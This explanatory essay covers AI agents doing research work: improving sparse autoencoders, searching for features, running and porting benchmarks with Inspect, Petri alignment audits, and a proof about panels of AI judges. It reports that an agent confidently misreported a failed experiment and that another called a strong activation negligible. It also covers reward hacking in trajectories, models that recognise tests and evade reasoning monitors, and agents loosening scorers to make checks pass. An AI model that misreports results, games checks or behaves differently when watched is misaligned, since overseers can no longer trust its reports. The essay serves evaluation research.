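$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the SAE's direction and $d_i$ the true one, both of length 1.

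The best of the five SAE designs tested was the Matryoshka SAE. It has to reconstruct the activation from its first 128 features alone, and also from its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096. It reached an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Ordinary classifiers trained on the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974, so there was clear room for improvement.

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) describes giving this problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Claude Code ran in a loop on a server, with a prompt to follow the instructions in a file called TASK.md. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained the SAE and wrote a report. Chanin read some of the results and occasionally edited the file's list of ideas to try.

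F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, about the same as the supervised classifiers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. To simulate a perfect encoder, Chanin also trained a decoder on the true feature strengths and got an MCC of about 0.87. If that is close to the maximum for 4,096 features, Claude's changes achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement in MCC.

**Who thought of what.** Chanin had fixed the data, the width and the scores in advance, and left open how to change the SAE. Five changes made up the improvement:

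| Change | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Falling $k$ | Starts training with more active features and lowers the number to the target | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Detached inner levels | Stops the middle Matryoshka levels from influencing the smaller ones | An option in Chanin's code, which Chanin also suggested in the task file |
| LISTA encoder | Corrects the first set of readings once before choosing the final features | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
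| TERM loss | Gives slightly more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructs badly | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | Puts the most often active features into the smallest Matryoshka level | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

Claude originated two of the five ideas, the LISTA encoder and the TERM loss. For each, it found a paper online and adapted the method without a hint, although Chanin had told it to read about related fields. Chanin says the LISTA encoder added a few percentage points and the TERM loss gave a very minor gain. Once the other ideas were in the file, Claude had no trouble understanding, coding and testing them, but Chanin isn't sure it would have come up with many of them alone.

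**The LISTA encoder.** An ordinary SAE reads all its features in a single pass. LISTA, short for "learned iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm", goes back and corrects the first reading. Claude's version has four steps:

1. Encode the activation as usual to get a reading $p_0$ for every feature, and keep the $k$ largest as $f_0$.
2. Decode $f_0$ and subtract the result from the activation. The remainder $r$ is what the first pass got wrong.
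3. Pass $r$ through the same encoder weights and add 0.3 times the result to the first readings, so that $p_1 = p_0 + 0.3\,W_{\text{enc}}\,r$.
4. Keep the $k$ largest values of $p_1$.

A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose the activation is (1, 0, 0.5), which is feature A at full strength plus feature C at half strength. The SAE may keep two features, its offsets are zero, and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder.

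| Feature | Direction | First reading | Reading of the remainder | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | −0.36 | 0.89 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.42 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The first pass picks A and B. B isn't in the activation and scores 0.60 only because its direction overlaps with A's. A and B together reconstruct the activation badly, and the remainder lowers B's score and raises C's, so the second pass correctly picks A and C.

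With more than three rounds of correction, or with separate encoder weights for each round, the SAE explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same pattern in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their features one at a time. Of the five designs, these SAEs had the best reconstructions, but their F1 and MCC were poor, apparently because they exploit accidental overlaps between directions. If Chanin had told an agent to minimise reconstruction error, it would probably have chosen the extra rounds or separate weights, despite the worse match to the true features.

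In one round, a bug in Claude's code kept the experiment from testing the idea at all, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. Claude found the bug and repeated the experiment only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was actually running. A false negative like this is easy to miss, because a researcher skimming a list of failed ideas has little reason to look at any one of them. Chanin also found that Claude tended to keep building on the first things that worked and needed some nudging to try anything very different.

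### Noise, overfitting and real language models

A coauthor of the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) objected in the comments on Chanin's post. The paper used AlphaEvolve to generate and score about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe. However, the gains on test data were smaller than the optimised score had suggested, and the team attributes a large early improvement to "climbing randomness".

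If an agent scores 2,500 equally good designs and every score contains random error, the top score will be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. The commenter suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise of this kind, since AI systems can try far more ideas than people can. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by scoring each design with several seeds and tracking measures that AlphaEvolve wasn't optimising.

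Chanin agreed that much of this was probably happening on SynthSAEBench too, and advised against assuming that the changes help real SAEs. But Chanin argued that the method is worth using even if 90% of its output is noise, as long as the other 10% contains real insights or gives a researcher new ideas.

Random seeds probably can't explain most of the rise from 0.88 to 0.97. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design with five seeds, and for most designs the spread in scores was too small to see on their graphs. Small gains, such as the one from the TERM loss, are less certain. Overfitting to a single artificial model is a larger worry, because Claude scored every idea on the same 16,384 features. Chanin also suspects overfitting, and planned to build a set of synthetic models with different properties. A second researcher ran several Claude agents on the same benchmark and reached an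 F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which drops any active feature whose removal wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. This second result shows that the score is fairly easy to raise, but the researcher hadn't tested the method on real SAEs either.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), a research system from Sakana AI, separates search from final evaluation more strictly. It requires one program to score ideas during the search and an independent program, with different data, to score the winning idea.

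Chanin tried the changes on real models but got no clear result. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at its weight of 0.3, and at lower weights Chanin couldn't tell the effect from noise. A proper comparison needs several seeds and several sparsity levels, and can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. Scores on SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, also conflicted. A change might raise the TPP score but lower the SCR score, though both test whether removing particular SAE features has the intended effect on a classifier without affecting other things.

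Two months later, Chanin's audit of SAEBench showed that neither score could have settled the question. The audit ran each test five times on the same SAE, from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2b. At one common setting, TPP averaged 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. At other settings, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. A perfect artificial SAE also scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones.

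The audit then compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the four designs with any confidence, and four of those were simple reconstruction measures. On nine others, the winning design was different for each seed. An agent optimising one of those nine would mostly be choosing seeds, and faster training or a better agent wouldn't change that. The most reliable higher-level test used 113 datasets, compared with 5 in an older version, so better tests are possible but still need to be built.

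### Ordinary use

Most uses of agents in SAE research are less ambitious than this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that predict whether a model is about to write faulty code. They disclose that Claude Code wrote the analysis code from their specifications and that they reviewed and tested all of it by hand. They designed the experiments and interpreted the results themselves.

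In the core of Tahimic and Cheng's method, Gemma-2-2b attempts 1,000 short Python problems, and an answer counts as correct if it passes all three tests. The program records the activations at the last token before each answer and runs them through SAEs that Google has already trained. It discards any feature that activates on more than 2% of general text. For each remaining feature, it computes a t-statistic comparing the feature's strength before correct and incorrect answers, then picks the feature with the highest value across all 26 layers. These steps leave an agent very little to decide, and a person can check each one against a few examples.

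The interpretation is harder to get right. The best error-predicting feature has an F1 of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that it could serve as an alarm that tells developers which code to review. But the model fails about 70% of these problems anyway, so an alarm that went off every time would also have an F1 of about 0.82. Their other measure, AUROC, better reflects the feature's value. It is about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, fixed 4.04% of the wrong answers but made 14.66% of the right ones wrong. Reviewing the code line by line wouldn't have revealed the problem with the F1 score, because the code computes it correctly.

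### Finding and using a feature

After an SAE is trained, the next step is to find a feature that represents a given concept. Africa counts this step as open-ended work. In September 2026, Tan, He and colleagues tested how well agents do it, in *SAEScientist-Bench*, using 20 concepts such as Portuguese text, cats, tax filings and descriptions of clinical symptoms. For each concept, an agent had to search 131,072 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT and submit the best one.

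The agent works by writing its own test sentences. It can send up to 64 at a time and see either which features they activate most or how strongly they activate features it has already picked out. For Portuguese, it might send a Portuguese sentence, a Spanish translation and an English sentence about Portugal. Once it has submitted a feature, the benchmark scores it in three ways on texts that the agent hasn't seen:

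- *Rank* compares how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept with a reference feature chosen by experts. If the two features' average positions among all 131,072 are $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$, the score is $100 \times 2r_{\text{exp}}/(r_f + r_{\text{exp}})$, so matching the experts gives 100.
- *Selectivity* measures how well the feature separates those texts from similar-looking controls. The score is $100 \times (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$, with a minimum of zero.
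- *Steering* measures how much adding the feature's direction brings the concept into the model's answers. A judge model rates the answers from 0 to 4, and the score is the gain over no steering or a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of 4.

Tan and colleagues ran ten agents three times each. The table gives the reference features and five of the agents.

| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
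|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity but reached only about half their steering score. The steering comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they could measure activations during the search but couldn't try steering, and some of the reference features came from a public list of features already known to steer well. The steering strengths were also set differently. The benchmark tuned them for the agents' features to avoid garbled output, while the reference features kept preset strengths.

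The mistakes in reading evidence are harder to excuse. In two cases, the agent ran the right experiment but chose a feature that its own results should have ruled out. In one Portuguese run, Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible test sentences, then submitted a feature that activated at 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on its English translation. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that activated at 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and called this response negligible in its report.

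Agents can also do this well. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44.00 and 24.54. It concluded that the feature was detecting the letters "cat" and switched to the one the experts had chosen.

### Grading an explanation

SAEScientist-Bench can score a feature automatically because Tan and colleagues had already chosen the concept and collected texts for it. It is harder to grade an agent that has to explain in words what part of a model does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied this with circuits, the small groups of components that carry out one task inside a model. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink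 to" with "Mary", using 18 attention heads that researchers have sorted into six groups. (Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens.)

Haklay and colleagues took six circuits from published papers and gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in each. For every component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments, revised the hypotheses and wrote a final explanation. GPT-5 matched these explanations to the published ones. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but it did no better overall than a baseline in which Claude saw one fixed set of results and answered immediately.

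The study found several reasons to distrust such a comparison. One is that a published answer can be wrong or incomplete. For example, one paper had labelled a head in the Pythia-160M model a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head more accurately than the paper did would have lost marks.

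The agent may also know the answer already. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and say what each one does. To find out how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the agent's experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply only when noise made up more than 70% of each result. So Claude did use the evidence to some extent, but it could have stayed accurate at moderate noise levels either by remembering the answer or by interpreting noisy results well.

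Finally, two systems can reach the same explanation in very different ways. The agent tested its ideas on new sentences, which the baseline couldn't do, but a grader who sees only the final explanation gives no credit for that testing.

As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured the effect of every swap and scored each grouping from −1 to 1. A higher score means that heads are more interchangeable with others in their group than with heads outside it. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the baseline's −0.08. Results varied a lot between runs. On a task about acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the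 published grouping, but its average over fifteen groupings was −0.02.

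## Building and running benchmark suites

Running a suite of benchmarks on a new model is another of Africa's examples of specified execution. In practice it consists of four jobs:

1. porting a published benchmark, which means rewriting its questions, procedure and scoring rules for a common framework;
2. running the ported benchmark on a model;
3. checking the logs for answers that counted as right or wrong for a bad reason;
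4. interpreting the score.

Porting a benchmark can take weeks, but it only has to be done once. Running the ported benchmark on another model then takes a single command. Checking the logs takes a lot of reading, which agents can speed up. Interpreting the results is the least specified of the four tasks, because it depends on whether the benchmark measures what researchers care about.

### How Inspect divides an evaluation

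The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, first released in May 2024, is an open-source framework for evaluating language models. The institute develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Every evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer to each one, and a scorer that grades the answers. The documentation has two introductory examples:

| Part | SimpleQA | Capture the flag |
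|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Short factual questions with their answers | Hacking challenges, each with a hidden piece of text called a flag |
| Solver | Sends the question to the model once | Runs an agent that can use a command line inside a sandbox, with up to three attempts |
| Scorer | Asks a model whether the response matches the answer | Checks whether the flag appears in the agent's answer |

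To run the SimpleQA example, a researcher types `inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna`. The command specifies the evaluation and the model separately, so the researcher can test another model by changing one name. Inspect loads the dataset, gives each sample to the solver, forwards the solver's requests to the chosen model and passes the output to the scorer. It can connect to models from more than 20 providers. If teams wrote separate code for each pairing of 200 evaluations with 20 providers, they would need 4,000 programs, whereas a common framework requires only 200 evaluations and 20 connections.

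The evaluations are in a companion collection called Inspect Evals. Benchmarks that test agents used to be slow and complicated to set up, but the UK AI Security Institute says users can now run those in the collection against any model with one command. The notes for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommend 100 GB of free disk space, and a few evaluations need up to 32 GB of memory.

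One command can also hide a choice that affects the score. In one of Inspect's tutorial examples, a model grades short answers about computer security. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, so a researcher who changes only the model name also changes the grader, and may mistake a lenient grader for a better model. The tutorial's command avoids this by naming Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. An agent told to "run this benchmark on both models" could overlook the setting, and neither run would produce an error.

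### Volunteers porting benchmarks by hand

Moving an existing evaluation into the Inspect framework took a lot of work before coding agents could do much of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, adopted Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the team expected that moving its existing evaluations might take weeks and would create new bugs.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers built evaluations for Inspect Evals, which then had just over 70. Each group worked for five weeks, with one technical project manager for five to ten engineers. After a week of onboarding, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, method, scoring and checks. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began. The volunteers then wrote the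 code, tested one another's versions on part of the data and submitted a final version with a report.

A benchmark had to pass the automated tests, and somebody also read its logs to check that a strong model or a person could complete the samples. If a broken tool makes a task impossible, every model fails it, and a reader may conclude that the models lack the ability.

The volunteers also ran leading models on part of the benchmark and compared the results with those from the original implementation. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%, which occurred fairly often because papers left out settings such as the temperature (how random the model's word choices are) or the exact model version. To limit costs, volunteers often used a random 10–20% of the data or spent at most $100. They had to repeat these manual tests whenever an implementation changed, and Abbas and colleagues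 wanted to automate the repeat tests.

One remaining problem was that users didn't trust the implementations enough to skip their own checks. The maintainers reported this in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site for charitable grants. Their request for feedback in September 2025 had drawn detailed replies from six staff members of the UK institute and two from its US counterpart.

### The workflows for coding agents

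By 2026, the Inspect Evals maintainers had written down much of this process as instructions for coding agents. They used Claude Code to develop the workflows in *AGENTS.md*, which a person can start with a one-line request. Four of these workflows cover most of the work on an evaluation.

**Fixing an evaluation.** The agent goes through a checklist of standards from top to bottom. For each item, it first rates its confidence that it understands the requirement:

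| Confidence | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| High | Makes any change needed and ticks the item |
| Medium | Records its doubts in a file called UNCERTAINTIES.md, then tries to meet the requirement anyway |
| Low | Records its doubts, changes nothing and leaves the item unticked |

At the end, the agent runs the evaluation on a couple of samples with a cheap model and writes a summary. A reviewer can start with the file of uncertainties instead of rereading every line. But the file only covers doubts the agent has. An agent that confidently misreads a scoring rule will change the code, tick the item and record nothing in the file. The overclaiming in RECLAIM showed that an agent's confidence is a weak guide to where the errors are.

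When reviewing an evaluation, the agent reads the code and changes nothing. For each problem, it notes the relevant standard, the location and a suggested fix, and drafts a polite comment labelled as coming from an agent. A related workflow automatically reviews proposed changes to the repository. It reads the code without running it, like the judge in PaperBench's Code-Dev mode, so it can't show that the evaluation works.

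**Checking trajectories.** A trajectory is the record of everything an agent did during a test. A tool called Inspect Scout gives the logs to a model, which looks for signs that a result is invalid. Apart from a short summary of why each attempt succeeded or failed, the default checks look for

- failures caused by something outside the task, such as a network fault or a missing package;
- correct answers that the scorer rejected because of their format;
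- successes through reward hacking;
- refusals on ethical or safety grounds.

A user can ask for further checks and decide whether each one should invalidate a success, a failure or both. For example, if a model solves 40 of 100 tasks but 6 of those successes are reward hacking, only 34 are real. The maintainers ask for at least 100 samples where possible, and consider an error rate of 10% or less good and 5% or less ideal. They also warn that the automatic check may miss subtle problems that a person would notice.

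To write an evaluation report, the agent first runs five samples to measure token use. It picks three models from at least two providers, preferably ones the original paper tested. It then estimates how many samples it can run for $5 per model, using the most expensive model's price so that all three get the same number. The user runs the full command, and the agent turns the logs into a table. In the newer version, Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report*, a program builds the table and lists each result beside the published figure.

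Inspect Evals' *CI Maintenance Workflows* requires an agent fixing a broken evaluation to reproduce the failure first, then rerun the same command to show that the fix worked. The agent may not skip the test, hide the error, swap the real dataset for a dummy one or loosen the scorer until it accepts the broken output. Any of these would remove the warning but leave the evaluation broken. If the agent can't reproduce or fix the problem, it must report this in a draft for a person to take over.

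The agent also has to decide whether a repair needs a new version number. Suppose 10 of an evaluation's 100 samples crash and don't count toward the score, and a model answers 54 of the other 90 correctly, scoring 60%. If a repair makes those 10 samples work and the model fails them all, its score falls to 54%, although neither the model nor the scoring rule has changed.

### What people still do

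The Inspect Evals maintainers have changed their process since they wrote the first agent workflows. *About the Register* explains that the repository stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. By then it had more than 120 implementations containing over 200 tasks, and checking every submission thoroughly was taking too much effort. New evaluations now stay in their authors' repositories, and Inspect Evals keeps a register that points to a fixed version of each.

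A program checks every new Inspect Evals entry for basic requirements, such as a public repository. Claude then reads the code to see whether the evaluation looks runnable, matches its description and is free of security problems such as code that steals passwords. Claude can block an entry, but a maintainer can override it, and an author can appeal. The maintainers have automated more of the checking, but the old quality checklist is now optional guidance for authors.

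As of late 2026, people still have several parts of the work:

- *Paying for and starting the main run.* The agent suggests the command and estimates the cost. It shouldn't offer to run the command itself, although the user can ask it to.
- *Reviewing and testing code.* According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, a person must do this for all production code that an agent writes. The agent can only submit a draft, and the person marks it as ready.
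- *Talking to human reviewers.* Contributors have to write these replies themselves.
- *Approving changes.* A human review is necessary before a change becomes part of the repository.

Since the November 2026 release, only contributors the maintainers have approved in advance can propose code changes. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers call the best current arrangement a "centaur", a person and an AI working together, and say this reflects their experience with current agents and isn't a prediction.

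### How many samples a score needs

The example table in the earlier report instructions gives three models scores of 60%, 40% and 60%, each with a standard error of 0.245. The standard error is the typical distance between a score on a random sample of questions and the score on all such questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}$$

where $p$ is the share correct and $n$ the number of questions. With 3 correct answers out of 5, this gives $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 4} \approx 0.245$. The model that scored 40% got just one question fewer right than the others, which says almost nothing about which model is better. The May 2026 version of the instructions uses 100 samples in its example, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.24/99} \approx 0.049$.

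People often turn a standard error into a 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For 3 out of 5, the interval would run from 12% to 108%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that intervals of this kind work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but aren't adequate for small ones. UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong answers, because it always stays between 0% and 100% and works better on small samples. For a score of 60%, the figures are:

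| Questions | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 23% to 88% |
| 20 | 0.112 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 0.049 | 50% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 57% to 63% |

If the budget allows fewer than 20 samples, the agent has to warn the user that the run is too small. Twenty samples are enough to reveal a badly broken evaluation, but the table shows that they are too few to rank two similar models. They are also too few to confirm that a port closely matches the original. If the true score is 60%, even a perfect port tested on 100 random questions would miss the published score by more than 5 percentage points about a quarter of the time, and a volunteer would then look for a bug that didn't exist.

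Comparing two models question by question gets more information from the same data. Imagine that model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 50. If a researcher treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference is about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the models might be equally good. But suppose the logs show that only A was right on 14 questions and only B on 4, and that they did equally well on the remaining 82. The researcher can give each question a difference $d$ of 1, −1 or 0 and use

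$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{SD(d)}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.414}{10} = 0.041$$

The interval is now about 2 to 18 points, which favours A. This only works if both models answered the same questions and the logs are still available. Asking the same five questions many times evens out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't replace a larger sample, because the five questions may still be unusually easy or hard.

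### The MACHIAVELLI port

A June 2026 port of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark shows how a person and an agent divide this work. The benchmark measures how often a model acts unethically while trying to unlock achievements in text adventure games. The scoring program counts achievements and three kinds of unethical behaviour: seeking power, harming other characters' wellbeing, and specific violations such as killing, stealing or spying. Language models had labelled the scenes in advance, and the benchmark's creators found that these labels correlated well with human labels.

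The developer who moved MACHIAVELLI to Inspect had trouble with the original code because it rarely stated what type of data each variable held. Claude worked out the types by tracing where values came from in the code. It also wrote nearly all of a new file describing the structure of the game data, based on the data files. This work is tedious but easy to verify, because the description can be checked directly against those files.

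Reading the old code also turned up two details of the method that affect the scores. First, the model sees only the current scene, not the game's history. The paper mentions this, but so briefly that a reader could easily miss it. Second, when a model doesn't reply with an option's number, the program picks an option at random. The developer couldn't find this rule in the paper.

The random choice matters because MACHIAVELLI sets its scale so that a player who always chooses at random scores 100, and lower scores mean less unethical behaviour. A model that often answers in the wrong format will therefore score closer to 100, whatever its ethics. Claude Haiku, for example, almost always began its replies by writing that it needed to think carefully, despite an instruction to output only a number. An agent porting the benchmark from the paper alone might have counted such replies as errors,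 or prompted the model again, and got different scores for the same model.

The developer also had to fix a smaller mismatch. The original program treated a missing score as zero, but Inspect requires every run to report the same set of scores.

Surprisingly, current Claude models often did little better than random play in the new runs, and on a few measures they did worse. Opus did badly on vandalism and Sonnet on spying. However, each model played each game only once, and Opus played just 24 of the 30 games because the developer ran out of credits. The Claude runs also used Inspect's multiple-choice format, which differs from the original procedure. The scores justify rerunning the benchmark with more repetitions, but it would be unwise to rank the models by them or compare them directly with the paper's figures.

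### Petri

MACHIAVELLI can only test situations already written into its fixed scenes. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has a model generate the situations. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A Petri audit has three roles. The *target* is the model under test. The *auditor* is a model that plays the user and simulates the rest of the target's surroundings. The *judge* is a model that reads the finished conversation and scores it. An audit goes as follows:

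1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, such as "Give the target a job in a company's accounts department, let it discover a fraud, and see whether it lies about this to an inspector."
2. The auditor writes a system message for the target and invents tools, perhaps an email account and a folder of invoices.
3. The target replies or tries to use a tool. The auditor makes up the tool's output, so no real email account has to exist.
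4. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another.
5. When the auditor ends the conversation, the judge scores the transcript on several scales.
6. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seed instructions.

Anthropic designed Petri to automate much of the work of building an alignment evaluation, which by hand involves creating environments, running models, reading transcripts and combining the results. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, runs on Inspect and comes with more than 170 seed instructions. A researcher can use it to test an idea about a model's behaviour without writing code for a new environment, but still has to choose the behaviour and decide what would count as evidence.

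This flexibility means two models never face quite the same test. The auditor reacts to what the target does, so a score depends on the auditor and the judge as well as on the target. A team that upgrades its auditor may find more misbehaviour in a model that hasn't changed. Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs in May 2026. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the accompanying version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently.

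Researchers need to check Petri's judge against human ratings separately for each scale. SA-Bench's judge mostly agreed with human checkers, but it was comparing code with written requirements. Judging whether a polite, incomplete answer is deceptive is harder, and people may disagree about it too.

Even high agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations contain real deception. The judge catches 18 of them and also flags 29 of the 980 honest ones (3%). It agrees with a perfect human grader on 969 of the 1,000 conversations, nearly 97%. But 29 of its 47 flags are wrong, and the measured deception rate is 4.7% when the true rate is 2%. A researcher can remove the false alarms by reading the 47 flagged conversations, but would also have to read a sample of the rest to look for the two that the judge missed.

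The report workflow for Inspect Evals includes an optional step that compares a judge with human labels and corrects the score accordingly. Inspect can also measure how closely several judges agree, using a standard statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

### When the model recognises the test

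An evaluation can measure the wrong thing even if the port is faithful, the sample is large and the judge is accurate. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* has a separate section on whether an evaluation's name, dataset and scoring fit what it claims to measure. Alignment tests have the additional problem that a model may behave better than it would in real use if it can tell it is being tested, in which case the score describes only its behaviour under observation.

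Petri is vulnerable to this because its companies, files and emails are all invented, and the details may not fit together. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the conversations more realistic. Version 3.0 adds a component called Dish, also to make them more realistic.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tests whether audits become more realistic when the auditor is given system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments, so that it has less to make up. The paper measures how often an audit passes for a real conversation, which it calls the realism win rate. In audits for reward hacking, this rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the share of audits in which the target cheated didn't change significantly.

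That is mildly reassuring, since the targets didn't cheat much more when the setting became more convincing. But most of the improved audits still didn't pass for real use, so the targets might have recognised both kinds of audit. They may also have recognised neither, because telling an audit from a real conversation is harder for a model in the middle of one than for somebody comparing transcripts.

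*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) excerpts OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model that month. According to the excerpts, the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which is one of the places where researchers look for such signs. If a model like this gets the same alignment score as its predecessor, its behaviour may be unchanged, or it may be worse in real use and better at spotting tests. Rerunning the same suite can't distinguish between these explanations.

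## Proving lemmas whose strategy is known

Mathematical proofs are attractive work for agents because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it, and a computer can check every step. In an evaluation, by contrast, a language model may behave differently once it recognises the test.

Africa counts proving a lemma as specified execution when the **proof strategy** is clear. The strategy is the plan for the proof, such as which known theorem to apply or which cases to treat separately. People use "proving something" to describe four different tasks, which leave the prover very different amounts to decide. Suppose an alignment theorist wants to know whether a panel of AI judges is more reliable than a single judge.

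| Task | What the theorist might ask for | What the agent still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a known route | "Use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the majority's error" | Only the algebra |
| Finding the route | "Show that the majority's error falls quickly as we add judges" | Which tools to use |
| Choosing the statement | "Work out what we should prove about panels of judges" | Which assumptions and conclusion capture the question |
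| Translating into Lean | "Write this finished proof so that a computer can check it" | How to express every definition exactly |

### A lemma about majorities

Suppose that $n$ judges vote independently on which of two debaters is right, and each votes correctly with probability 0.6. The strategy is to use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random variables is far from its expected value.

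Let $X_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ votes correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the number of correct votes. The average of $S$ is $0.6n$. The majority fails only if $S \le n/2$ (counting a tie as a failure), which means that $S$ is at least $0.1n$ below its average. For numbers between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$P(S \le \mathbb{E}[S] - t) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{n}\right)$$

With $t = 0.1n$, the right-hand side becomes

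$$\exp\left(-\frac{2 \times 0.01\,n^2}{n}\right) = \exp(-0.02n)$$

To reduce the error to 1%, the theorist needs $\exp(-0.02n) \le 0.01$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ge \ln(100)/0.02 \approx 4.605/0.02 \approx 230.3$, so 231 judges suffice. The bound is conservative. By the normal approximation, 231 such judges would be wrong about 0.1% of the time, and roughly 130 would be enough for 1%.

The inequality itself has a short proof, which is worth following because it shows exactly where each assumption enters.

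1. Pick any $\lambda > 0$. Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor, gives $P(0.6n - S \ge 0.1n) \le e^{-0.1\lambda n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(0.6n - S)}\big]$.
2. Because the judges are independent, the expectation splits into a product of $n$ factors, one for each judge.
3. Each $X_i$ stays within an interval of length 1, so each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. This is a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma.
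4. The bound is now $\exp(-0.1\lambda n + \lambda^2 n/8)$. It is smallest at $\lambda = 0.4$, where the exponent is $-0.04n + 0.02n = -0.02n$.

A current model can write out this proof in seconds. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish whether real judges are independent, and step 2 fails if they tend to make the same mistakes. Africa reports that juries in Google DeepMind's debate work were too correlated.

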